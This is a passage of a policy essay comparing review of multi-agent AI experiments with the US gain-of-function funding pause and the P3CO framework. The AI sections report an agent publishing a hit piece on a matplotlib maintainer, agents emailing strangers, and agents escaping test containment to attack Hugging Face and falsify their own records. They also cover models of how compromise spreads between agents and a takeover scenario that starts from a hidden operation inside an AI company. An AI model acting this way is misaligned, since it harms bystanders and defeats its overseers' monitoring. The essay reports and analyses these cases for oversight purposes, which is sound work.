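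Rob Pike, who helped create the language Go, was angrier and said so publicly. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, Willison (2025) reconstructed how the email to Pike was produced. One agent found his address, wrote six paragraphs of thanks and sent them within about six minutes. The agents had divided the work among themselves at the start of the week, but the instruction to do as much as possible explains most of the email volume. Ten agents working separately under the same instruction would probably have annoyed about as many people.

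On December 26, soon after people complained, the operators told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't written to them first. The agents began preparing contributions to open-source software instead, and within the hour the operators also banned code contributions and comments on GitHub. Adam Binksmith, one of the project's creators, acknowledged that the email rule should probably have come when the agents first wrote to charities.

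Binksmith also thought the emails had wasted very little of people's time. That may be right, but Willison objected that no human had reviewed the messages before they went to people who had nothing to do with the experiment. That objection is the most relevant to prior review. By December the operators had a written account of what their agents did with email, and anyone reviewing the new goal could have asked about it. The project has since grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day, according to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

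### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, closed a code contribution from an agent called MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw. Willison (2026) recounts that the agent responded with a link to a blog post attacking Shambaugh. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the post, which accused him of "gatekeeping" and of rejecting the code because an AI had written it. Ars Technica later withdrew a story about the incident because it contained invented quotations, as the 404 Media headline indicates.

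The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh's series of posts on The Shamblog, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reproduces the operator's statement. The operator had set up the agent as "a kind of social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software, and mostly sent it messages of five to ten words. After the attack, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running for six more days. The agent went quiet after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down.

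Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that no agent was involved. One reason for the 75% is that the post appeared eight hours into 59 hours of activity at regular intervals, day and night, as The Shamblog describes. A person is very unlikely to have typed everything by hand on that schedule. The schedule is weaker evidence against the operator having directed or approved the post, since the operator could have messaged the agent at any point.

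Posts by other agents might have influenced this agent's personality file, but nothing shows that they did. The operator said the agent had spent some time on Moltbook early on. The agent was allowed to rewrite the file, and the operator did not know when the line "Don't stand down" had appeared in it. However, some of the file's other lines have spelling mistakes that suggest a human author. The AI Incident Database lists Moltbook alongside OpenClaw as an alleged developer of the system, which goes well beyond this evidence. Its list of those harmed is also broad and includes open-source maintainers, matplotlib's users and GitHub's users as well as Shambaugh.

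On the available evidence, the best-known case of an agent harming a bystander involved a single agent with a blog. A review rule that covered only collectives would have missed it.

### How one case becomes many

Suppose 1,000 agents each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing something harmful unprompted, such as sending strangers a false claim. We should expect one case if they work separately, but that case may lead to others if the agents can read one another's messages.

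*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) borrows the reproduction number R from research on computer worms. It defines R as k × p, where k is the number of agents that read each message and p is the chance that a reader both follows the message and passes it on. If each message reaches 20 agents and 4% of them follow it and pass it on, each case causes 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 further cases on average. Starting from one case, the successive rounds average 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, which add up to 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 cases.

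At 6%, each case causes 1.2 more, so each round is instead larger than the last. The twentieth round after the start has about 38 cases (1.2²⁰), bringing the total to about 225. The first agent is the same as before, and readers still ignore the message 94% of the time.

An operator could cause the same jump without changing the agents, because 30 readers at 4% also gives 1.2. Testing agents one at a time can't reveal this, since k is a property of the network. On a forum where every agent reads every post, k rises with each agent that joins. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* considers such a forum in StockAgent, a trading system built by academics, and calculates that even the most resistant model it lists would pass the threshold of 1 with more than ten agents.

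Agents that hardly ever misbehave by themselves may still join in harmful behaviour that is already under way, so p may not be tiny. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence for this from tests of four models on 20 scenarios. Given a normal task, the models took a prohibited action 0–5% of the time. When the researchers inserted a record of unsafe work already in progress and told the model to continue, the rate was 40–95%. That was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when they asked directly for the same harmful result, so the half-finished work itself raised the rate.

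But these percentages are not values of p. The models received the unsafe work as if it were the earlier part of their own task, which probably influences them more than a stranger's post would. Wu and colleagues also didn't measure whether the models passed anything on, and they state that they have not demonstrated a self-sustaining cascade.

Papadopoulos and colleagues come closer to measuring actual spread. They put six agents on a shared coding project and instructed one to promote an idea through messages. An agent counted as converted if it later advocated the idea in its own memory file. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, generally spread better. When the first agent could message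 only one other, the idea seldom spread beyond that second agent.

So p depends on the model, the message and the route, whereas the simple calculation uses one number for everything. It leaves out several other things that matter:

- **Luck.** If the 20 readers react independently, a chain at 6% still dies out about two times in three. The average of 38 comes from the remaining third, which have over a hundred cases each in that round.
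- **Shared models.** Copies of one model tend to choose alike, so they may nearly all accept a message or nearly all ignore it.
- **Popular agents.** In the simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), the three largest spreaders infected 19, 16 and 12 agents directly, and each was the most-read agent in its run. Restricting one such agent could do more good than the average suggests.
- **Running out of readers.** In a population of 1,000, a chain that has reached 225 agents will keep meeting ones it has already converted. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that R fell below 1 for this reason, and that total infections grew roughly in a straight line.
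- **Resistance.** *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that risky instructions were more likely than others to draw replies enforcing some norm. Agents can also recover, and owners can intervene.

Compromise can spread further when different groups of agents interact. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. Each compromised agent in a well-connected group causes 0.75 new cases in its own group and 0.40 in a group of more isolated agents that use the first group's output. Each compromised isolated agent causes 0.45 new cases in its own group and 0.55 in the connected group. The spread would die out in either group alone, but because the groups keep reinfecting each other, new cases grow by a factor of about 1.09 per round. Two laboratories could therefore make their separately safe experiments unsafe by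 letting their agents interact.

The calculation also counts cases without weighing them. Two hundred unwanted thank-you notes may matter less than one stolen password.

### Tests that reached real systems

About 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). They were among about 1,200 agents that had communicated despite being meant to stay isolated. Tests by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also affected the outside world. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a later Anthropic update cover four incidents involving real systems, and AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

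Calling an experiment "contained" is therefore a prediction that can fail. OpenAI and Anthropic predicted that their agents could not reach outsiders. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools, and did not anticipate that they would use it to act against real people. Experimenters may not notice when such a prediction fails. OpenAI took about a week to learn of the attack, and Anthropic found in July that its earliest incident dated from April. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by then hadn't noticed anything either. So a reviewer also needs to ask how soon anyone would find out if containment had failed.

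### Harm so far and harm feared

The recorded harm is real but limited. People lost time, one maintainer suffered a public attack, and companies had credentials taken and production data read. In one of Anthropic's incidents, code a model had published ran on 15 real systems. AISI found no evidence that its agents' actions had caused real-world harm. None of these accounts describes a death or a lasting breakdown of an essential service.

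Some researchers fear a far worse harm, in which people lose control of AI companies and governments. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the attack's outside investigators, notes that six months earlier, the typical publicly documented case of an AI cheating on a test involved a single agent that edited the test or looked up the answers. In the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand agents worked together and tried to falsify the records of their own actions. Cotra thinks that after one more jump of this size, agents might try hard to keep a hidden operation going inside an AI company, and in August expected them to be capable of it in about six months. Such an operation could draw in newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. People could lose control if the company, and later governments, came to depend on the compromised systems.

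Readers who replied to Cotra raised several doubts. One went through possible ways of seizing power, such as robots or weapons, and thought that most would be out of reach within six months. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the six-month estimate applies only to the first step, the hidden operation. Another reader suggested that the agents weren't "rogue" but were trying very hard to finish their task. Perhaps so, but an agent is still concealing its actions even if it does so to finish a task. A third asked why OpenAI hadn't disconnected the machines from the internet. That is a fair criticism of the test, though once a test is under way, disconnecting them helps only if somebody knows there is a reason to.

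The experiments and incidents themselves provide better evidence for doubt. Papadopoulos and colleagues call self-spreading ideas a "real but currently limited risk" because they are brittle, somewhat costly to make and fairly easy to block. Ordinary defences also worked. A human maintainer refused the malicious code that an agent submitted during AISI's test, and a public registry's security systems removed the package in Anthropic's incident after about an hour. AISI is less reassured, noting that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on an alert person instead of a technical barrier.

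Past incidents can't establish how likely a catastrophe is. Anthropic's July review found six affected runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while AISI's rate was about one in 12. AISI's rate comes from a single, very permissive test, with some safety filters off and an instruction that sometimes made the task look impossible, whereas Anthropic's covers many kinds of tests. Neither rate can be applied to a new experiment. Even pathogen researchers, who have a much longer record of laboratory accidents, have not agreed on the odds of an escape.

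The argument from catastrophic risk also applies to some experiments much more than others. Cotra's scenario begins inside a leading AI company, with its newest models and a great deal of computing power. A few dozen agents that send thank-you notes are far from those conditions, so the case for reviewing them has to rest on the smaller harms bystanders have already suffered. The tests closest to Cotra's scenario are ones their designers would have described as contained.

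## The US funding pause of 2014 to 2017 and the dispute over risk estimates

A pause stops a whole class of work while officials write rules for it. Unlike a ban, it is meant to end. Officials do not have to assess individual proposals before it starts, so a government can impose one quickly, even while experts disagree about how dangerous the work is. But officials must define the class before they have studied the risks, so they may stop harmless work along with dangerous work. The US government expected its pause on funding for certain gain-of-function research to last a year, but it lasted more than three.

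### The ferret experiments

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread between people. Virologists wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so. In September 2011, Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his group had made the virus contagious in ferrets, as *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* recounts. Flu researchers often use ferrets as a substitute for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who runs laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached the same general conclusion by a different method. According to *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments*, Fouchier's group genetically engineered H5N1 itself, while Kawaoka's combined it with H1N1, another flu virus. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies.

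The two groups submitted their papers to the journals Science and Nature. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) describes what followed. US officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the government on legitimate research that others could misuse, what the journals should do. The board, which could only give advice, first recommended leaving out details that would help someone misuse the work. In March 2012, after the researchers had revised their papers, it recommended publishing both in full, unanimously for one and by 12 votes to 6 for the other. NSABB's *Meeting Summary* (2016) mentions that the board found legal and logistical barriers to redaction. The viruses already existed by the time the board gave its advice, so it could affect only what other people learned about them.

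In January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced that they would stop trying to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals for 60 days. They extended this moratorium and ended it after a year. Nobody could enforce it, but the leaders of both controversial studies had signed it. Meanwhile, NIH discussed a draft funding rule with flu researchers, and its parent department, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), issued the rule in February 2013. The rule required officials above the funding agency to approve H5N1 experiments of this kind before the government would pay for them.

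### Stopping the money

The next crisis began in 2014, when US government laboratories reported several accidents, none involving engineered viruses. They had shipped live anthrax bacteria that should have been inactivated, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with H5N1. Because these were the country's leading biological laboratories, the accidents also raised doubts about safety at other laboratories. A group of scientists called the Cambridge Working Group urged colleagues to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until the risks had been assessed quantitatively. Scientists for Science, a group that included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that researchers could do such work safely and that its results were too unpredictable for an accurate risk-benefit analysis.

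On October 17, 2014, the US government stopped releasing new funds for projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful in mammals or better at spreading between them by the respiratory route. HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014) explains that the government chose these viruses because they can cause serious illness and spread easily by that route, and so could cause a pandemic. The pause covered every influenza virus, including mild ones. It did not cover computer models, work on isolated genes, or tests of natural strains, unless a test was likely to make a strain more dangerous.

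The pause was mandatory only for researchers who needed new federal money or worked under a federal contract. Researchers who already had grants could choose whether to stop, and the government asked privately funded laboratories to join. The head of a funding agency could also exempt a project that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security".

NIH initially identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause, and HHS warned that the number could change as officials and researchers discussed the details. When the pause ended, NIH's director, Francis Collins, said that it had covered 21 projects and that 10 of them had received funding through exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. Nearly half the projects thus received an exemption meant for urgent work, which suggests that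 the pause's definition included a good deal of research the government wanted to continue.

### How many deaths should we expect?

In December 2014, two supporters of the pause estimated the expected deaths from one laboratory working for one year on a flu virus that is both deadly and transmissible (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014, *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*). They multiplied the chance that a worker becomes infected, the chance that the infection spreads worldwide, and the number of people a pandemic would kill.

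They estimated the chance of infection from US records on laboratories that handle especially dangerous pathogens. Laboratories at biosafety level 3, the second-highest of four levels, had reported 4 infections. The records covered 2,044 laboratory-years, which gives a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory per year. The true rate at level 3 may have been higher, because the 2,044 laboratory-years include laboratories at other levels.

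They put the chance of worldwide spread at 5% to 60%, based on simple models. A more detailed simulation had given 10% to 20%. Multiplying the 5% to 60% range by 0.2% gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year, or one pandemic every 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years.

Past flu pandemics had infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, which was then about 7 billion. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the virus would kill between 1% of those infected, if it had become much milder, and 60%, which was roughly the death rate among known human cases of H5N1. Those inputs give between 17 million and 1.6 billion deaths. The paper itself gives the range as 2 million to 1.4 billion, but the 2 million appears to be a slip, because only a figure near 20 million produces the paper's final lower estimate:

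- **Low estimate:** 0.01% × 20 million = 2,000 expected deaths per laboratory-year
- **High estimate:** 0.1% × 1.4 billion = 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year

An expected toll of 2,000 deaths a year is a long-run average. Almost every year nobody dies, and about once in 10,000 years many millions do.

As a check, Lipsitch and Inglesby used a second set of records, from laboratories run by an NIH institute, where workers had caught 3 infections in 634,500 hours. That is about one infection per 100 years of full-time work, which implies between 10,000 and more than 10 million expected deaths per worker-year.

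### Once in 33 billion years

Fouchier replied in January 2015 with an estimate for his own laboratory. Fouchier, in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, started from the same US records but pointed out that none of the reported infections involved a virus. He therefore put the risk below one infection per 70,000 worker-years, and multiplied by the ten people with access to his laboratory. Then he reduced the risk for each of the laboratory's precautions and for the properties of the virus. Here is how much each step lowers the risk compared with the estimate by Lipsitch and Inglesby:

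| Step | Fouchier's reasoning | Risk divided by about |
|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | No viral infections on record, and only ten workers | 14 |
| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | Assumed to help at least tenfold | 10 |
| Vaccinated staff | Vaccine prevents 65% of infections | 3 |
| Antiviral drug after any exposure | Drug prevents 80% of infections | 5 |
| Infected staff give off less virus | Assumed hundredfold, thanks to vaccine and drug | 100 |
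| Quarantine | One contact at most, instead of about 100 | 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets | Assumed to spread half as well between people | 2 |

Together, these steps reduce the risk by a factor of about 40 million. Fouchier concluded that an infection would spread beyond the worker less than once every 33 billion years. He also considered the assumed death tolls unrealistic, but at that probability even a pandemic that killed 1.6 billion people would add less than 0.05 expected deaths a year.

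Most of the gap comes from what happens after a worker is infected. The two factors of 100 together account for a factor of 10,000 out of the 40 million, but quarantine works only if somebody notices the exposure in time. If one infection in ten went unnoticed, quarantine couldn't help in those cases, and its average benefit would fall from a factor of 100 to about 9. Workers with unnoticed infections also wouldn't get the antiviral drug, so several precautions would fail at once. Multiplying the factors assumes that each precaution works independently of the others.

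In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) focused on unnoticed infections. Investigators had often failed to find the cause of a laboratory infection, which suggests that nobody noticed the original mistake. In three recent accidents at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), staff had taken dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they thought it was harmless. Fouchier's vaccinations and sealed cabinets would not protect people in the building that receives such a sample.

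They had several other objections to his numbers:

- They called the tenfold benefit of better facilities arbitrary, although they agreed that a fair assessment should give some credit for them.
- Clinical evidence suggested that the vaccine and drug would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, which is far short of a hundred.
- For many pathogens, the 0.2% infection rate came from workers who already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so Fouchier was counting those benefits twice.
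- Seeing no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years doesn't show that the rate is tiny. By a standard statistical rule, it could still be as high as 3 in 2,044, or about 0.15%, which is close to the original 0.2%.

The upper estimate by Lipsitch and Inglesby also has a weakness, because it uses the worst plausible value at nearly every step. A death rate of 60% would also be too high if many mild cases of H5N1 had gone unrecorded, as Fouchier argued. But the lower estimate is harder to dismiss. Even with Fouchier's tenfold reduction in risk for better facilities, it implies about 200 expected deaths a year from one laboratory. Lowering that number to practically zero requires the large reductions for quick detection and quarantine, which have the least evidence behind them.

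The two sides were also answering somewhat different questions. Fouchier assessed one unusually well-equipped laboratory, in Rotterdam, and wanted the research to restart wherever conditions were comparable. Lipsitch and Inglesby were concerned with a type of experiment that laboratories in many countries might copy, some with weaker precautions. A low risk estimate for the Rotterdam laboratory can support approving a proposal from there, but it is little help in deciding whether to let every laboratory proceed.

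### What the ferret work was good for

If Fouchier was right that a ferret-adapted virus would spread less well among people, the risk is lower, but one of the main reasons for making such a virus is also weaker. Supporters hoped that the mutations found in ferrets would help them recognise dangerous strains in nature. Lipsitch and Inglesby gave a hypothetical case in which only a quarter of ferret-adapted strains are dangerous to people. The risk would then fall to a quarter of their estimate, which is still very high. But if health officials looked for the same mutations in wild birds, three out of four strains they flagged would be harmless. Fouchier answered that researchers can still learn from ferrets how flu travels through the air, provided that they check the results carefully before applying them to people.

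Health officials did use the findings. CDC experts reported that they had sent teams to Cambodia because H5N1 samples there carried mutations seen in the ferret experiments. They had also treated such mutations as a warning sign in H7N9, another bird flu. Lipsitch and Inglesby accepted that officials had done this but saw no evidence that it had improved decisions, because nobody knew whether the flagged strains were more dangerous than others. Scientists had already associated one of these warning signs, the mutation E627K, with danger before the ferret studies. The virus behind the 2009 flu pandemic spread around the world without it, and Fouchier's own laboratory detected no change when it added the mutation to that virus.

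Belser, Barclay and colleagues report in *Ferrets as Models for Influenza Virus Transmission Studies and Pandemic Risk Assessments* that both the CDC and the World Health Organization consider how well a flu virus spreads between ferrets when they assess its pandemic potential. Such tests benefit public health, but testing a virus found in nature doesn't require making it more dangerous, and the pause generally allowed these tests.

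The experiments did show that a few mutations could make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals, and it is hard to see how a safer experiment could have proved this. In *The Epistemic Value of Gain of Function Experiments*, Casadevall, Fang and Imperiale (2023) argue that giving an organism a new property is a powerful way to identify causes. Their examples include the discovery that DNA carries genes. Their argument is a good defence of the method in general, but that discovery didn't require a pandemic virus. Lipsitch and Inglesby noted that some countries were stockpiling H5N1 vaccines before the ferret results appeared, and found no sign that the results had changed anyone's preparedness plans.

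They also thought supporters were making the wrong comparison. Money spent on these experiments can't go to surveillance, treatments or safer virology, so the experiments' benefits should be compared with those of spending the same money elsewhere. The experiments might lead to unexpected discoveries, but so might the alternatives. *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Galvani, 2014) gave the ethical version of this argument. It drew on a principle from the Nuremberg Code, the post-war rules on medical experiments, that researchers may risk human lives only for a sufficient benefit that they can't obtain more safely.

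During the pause, Kawaoka's group used a system that contained no live virus to look for changes that help an enzyme from bird flu work in mammalian cells. When the pause ended, he said in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* that he would now propose testing how those changes affect a virus's ability to reproduce. The safer experiments had identified candidate changes, but testing what they did in practice required a virus. Whether that last step is worth the risk depends on how much the answer would improve a health agency's decisions.

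### A thousand pages without the missing number

The pause was supposed to give the government time to settle such questions. NIH hired a private contractor, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) summarises the eight-month study, which covered laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse and benefits. Gryphon compared modified viruses with their natural counterparts to find out how much the modification adds to the risk, such as how much worse an accident would be with an enhanced strain than with a natural one.

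This approach left out how often a worker would become infected and start an outbreak, which was the number Fouchier and his critics disagreed about. Gryphon had too little data on accidents to include their probability. The board's working group praised the study in NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016), a draft for the full board, but explained why relative risks are hard to interpret. A small increase in a large risk may matter much more than a tenfold increase in a minute one.

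The results also depend on which natural virus serves as the comparison. For pandemic flu, Gryphon first chose the 1918 strain, which caused the deadliest flu pandemic on record. Almost any modified virus looks only slightly worse than that. For example, a modified strain with a risk score of 12 would be 20% riskier than the 1918 strain if that scored 10, but twelve times as risky as a mild strain that scored 1. Gryphon reasoned that the government already allowed work on the 1918 virus and so must consider that level of risk acceptable. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but someone who thinks work on the 1918 virus is too dangerous has no reason to accept that comparison.

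Outsiders had little time to check any of this. Klotz (2015) complained in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* of having less than a month to comment on a thousand pages, and so examined only the chapter on laboratory accidents.

NIH also commissioned an ethical analysis from Michael Selgelid of Monash University. *Gain-of-Function Research*, the resulting paper, reviewed the ethical literature and existing ways of deciding about risky research, then proposed a framework for judging these experiments. The board's working group drew on his analysis when choosing the values that reviewers should consider.

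### What the board recommended

On May 24, 2016, the board unanimously approved its recommendations. It concluded that only a small part of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight, namely work reasonably expected to create a pathogen likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. It recommended that experts from several fields give such proposals an additional review before the government decides whether to fund them, and that officials keep monitoring the projects the government funds.

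The board chose eight principles over a list of experiments that nobody should do. Among other things, the pathogen must be one that could arise naturally, the expected benefits must justify the risks, and the laboratory must be able to respond quickly to accidents. There must also be no safer way to answer the question equally well.

At the meeting, Nicholas Evans, a philosopher, asked whether the safer alternative in that last condition had to answer the same question or only a similar one. The board decided that it had to be the same question. In *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy* (2018), Evans later criticised this kind of rule for overlooking different experiments that serve the same purpose. Lipsitch raised a related objection in comments to CIDRAP. If the question is whether one particular strain can easily become transmissible in ferrets, only the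 dangerous experiment can answer it with certainty, so the condition is always met. A researcher can therefore satisfy the rule by asking a narrow enough question, even if the answer is of little use. A better test would compare the dangerous experiment with other ways of improving the same health decision.

The board also wanted the government to consider extending oversight to privately funded research, since a virus is equally dangerous whoever funds the work. It recommended considering a system to collect data on laboratory accidents, and added near misses after a Gryphon employee suggested them. Such data might eventually supply the missing probabilities. Gryphon's lead investigator told the board that its draft did not necessarily fit the study's findings on experiments that help viruses evade immunity.

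### Results and costs

The pause ended on December 19, 2017, when HHS adopted the P3CO framework for reviewing proposals one by one. It had lasted 38 months instead of the planned 12. The board took 19 months to deliver its advice, and the government took about another 19 to turn it into policy.

Critics of the research were only partly pleased. Lipsitch called the framework "a small step forward" and thought a proper review would reject experiments to enhance pandemic viruses. Inglesby praised the requirement for a review above the funding agency, but would have liked to see the framework working before the pause ended. Collins didn't consider the change particularly significant, because NIH had continued to assess and fund some of these studies during the pause.

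The government might never have written the rules if it hadn't needed them to end a pause. *Zika Virus Focuses the Gain-of-Function Debate* notes that the board approved a plan in 2007 for overseeing research open to misuse, but that the government adopted no such policy for almost five years, until the ferret papers forced it to act. No experiments were on hold during those years. By comparison, the first H5N1 funding rule appeared 13 months after researchers began their voluntary moratorium. This is some evidence that stopping work speeds up rule-making, but the publicity around the ferret papers also put pressure on officials, and the long federal pause shows that stopping work doesn't guarantee quick rules.

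The dispute over risk is unresolved, so it is unclear whether the pause made anyone safer. By Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate, the pause prevented at least 2,000 expected deaths for each year it kept one laboratory from making transmissible, deadly flu. Fouchier's estimate of the risk at his own laboratory was so low that stopping its work would have prevented practically no deaths.

The disruption to research is easier to identify, though nobody seems to have measured the total. Kawaoka told NPR (2014) that he had to pause H5N1 studies that the government had already approved, and warned of slower progress on vaccines and antiviral drugs. GBH's *Scientists Fight for Superbug Research as U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014) reported that the pause had interrupted efforts to develop a small-animal model for MERS. Researchers can use such animals to study the disease and test treatments, but they often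 have to adapt a virus before it makes the animals ill. Adapting the virus can count as making it more harmful in a mammal, even if the purpose is to help patients.

Ryan Ritterson of Gryphon told the board in 2016 that many scientists had stopped work because they weren't sure whether the pause covered it. The board's chair, Samuel Stanley, who supported some gain-of-function research, worried that the uncertainty had also discouraged young researchers from entering the field. Lipsitch and Inglesby, on the other side of the dispute, had raised part of the same concern in 2014, when they urged the government to clarify the boundaries quickly so that other flu research could continue. They also pointed out that the pause had affected only 18 of NIH's more than 250 active projects on these viruses. That count can't include scientists who stopped on their own or never applied.

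A national pause can also push research abroad. The *Zika* commentary raised this possibility in 2016, and Giordano and DiEuliis (2025), in *Dual use and gain-of-function research*, raised it again when the US government proposed a new pause. But American funding gave the United States some influence over research in other countries. Fouchier, for example, worked in the Netherlands with both European and American funding. When the pause ended, he told reporters that he hoped to resubmit his bird flu proposals, which the US government had approved and then put on hold.

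## Case-by-case review: the P3CO framework and the rules that replaced it

When the pause ended in December 2017, researchers could again apply for money to make pandemic viruses, but the most dangerous proposals now needed an extra review by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017), known as the P3CO ("potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight") framework, sets out the procedure.

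### A proposal's route through P3CO

Suppose a virologist asks NIH for money to find out which mutations would let a bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. Other scientists first judge the proposal's merits, as with any proposal. If they rate it well and NIH is considering funding it, NIH's own officials decide whether it needs the extra review.

The P3CO framework covers research that is reasonably anticipated to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". The pathogen must be likely both to spread easily and uncontrollably among people and to make many of them seriously ill or kill them. It counts as enhanced if someone has increased its transmissibility or virulence. Pathogens found in nature don't count as enhanced, however dangerous they are, and neither do strains that result from disease surveillance or vaccine production.

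The bird flu proposal would probably qualify, so NIH would refer it to HHS with an analysis of its risks and benefits and a plan to limit the risks. HHS then convenes a panel whose members should cover science, biosafety, biosecurity, law, ethics, public health preparedness and the development of drugs and vaccines, among other fields. The panel also hears the funding agency's perspective. It applies eight criteria, which resemble the principles NSABB had recommended:

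1. Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
2. The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
3. The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
4. No feasible and less risky method would answer the same question equally well.
5. The researcher and the institution have shown that they can work safely and respond quickly to accidents and security breaches.
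6. The researchers can be expected to communicate the results responsibly.
7. The type of funding lets the government manage the risks and oversee the work throughout.
8. The research is ethically justifiable.

The second criterion requires the pathogen to be dangerous, which may look backwards. It echoes NSABB's principle that the pathogen must be one that could arise naturally. Making one that could not would create a new threat without teaching anyone about an existing one.

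The panel can recommend funding, recommend against it, or recommend it on condition that the researcher changes certain experiments or takes more precautions. A proposal that fails any of the eight criteria gets a negative recommendation. The panel only advises NIH, which makes the decision and reports it to HHS and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). So the agency that wants to fund the work decides whether to send a proposal to the panel and whether to follow its advice.

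### Four projects in seven years

The panel reviewed four projects in all, according to *Research Reviews*, a web page of ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness. The first two, both on how bird flu spreads between mammals, were left over from the pause. Peer reviewers had approved them in 2013, and during the pause the researchers had to spend the money on other work. In 2018 the funding agency referred both to the panel, which accepted them with changes meant to increase the benefits and reduce the risks. NIH's infectious disease institute released the money in 2019. In both cases the panel found that no safer method would answer the same question equally well, the condition Lipsitch had criticised as too easy to meet.

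The panel found the dangerous parts of the other two projects unacceptable as proposed. One project, from a network of flu research centres, was referred in 2019, and NIH funded it without those parts. The other was referred in 2024, and NIH did not fund any of it.

The panel required changes to two of the four projects it reviewed and objected to the other two, so it was not approving projects automatically. But the record includes only the projects that the funding agency chose to refer, so it can't show whether four was the right number to review. The record would look the same whether NIH had received four dangerous proposals and referred them all, or had received forty and let thirty-six through without a referral.

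The panel also worked largely in secret. In early 2019, after news of the two approvals came out, Lipsitch and Inglesby complained publicly that the government had not announced them and would not disclose the panel's reasoning. ASPR still withholds the proposals that NIH turned down, because they were not funded. This keeps scientists' unpublished ideas from competitors, and perhaps keeps dangerous ideas from people who might misuse them. But it also means other researchers can't learn from a refusal what the panel considers too dangerous.

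### What the auditors found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the framework in *Public Health Preparedness* (2023). GAO used five tests that it also applies to nuclear safety and other areas where accidents are rare but could be very serious. The tests require an overseer to be able to carry out reviews, to share key information with those affected, to have enough technical experts, to be separate from the organisations it oversees, and to have the power to enforce its rules. GAO concluded that the framework did not fully meet them.

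GAO's main example was the phrase "reasonably anticipated", which HHS had never defined. One official could refer any proposal with a 5% chance of producing an enhanced pathogen, while another could wait until the chance was above 50%, without either breaking the rules. The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* reported that the panel had by then reviewed three proposals, all referred by NIH.

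In early 2023, the biosecurity board, NSABB, found another problem with the threshold. The framework applied only to pathogens likely to be both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent, which the board warned could miss some risky research. According to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*, the board wanted the definition to include moderately transmissible pathogens too. Simple arithmetic supports lowering the threshold. A virus that kills half of the 10,000 people it infects causes 5,000 deaths, while one that kills 1% of the billion people it infects causes 10 million. A strict reading of "highly virulent" could exclude the second virus.

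GAO recommended that HHS define "reasonably anticipated". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*, it also recommended that HHS tell the public who takes part in the reviews and what their expertise is. HHS neither agreed nor disagreed. Three years later, GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) noted that HHS had not carried out these recommendations as of December 2025.

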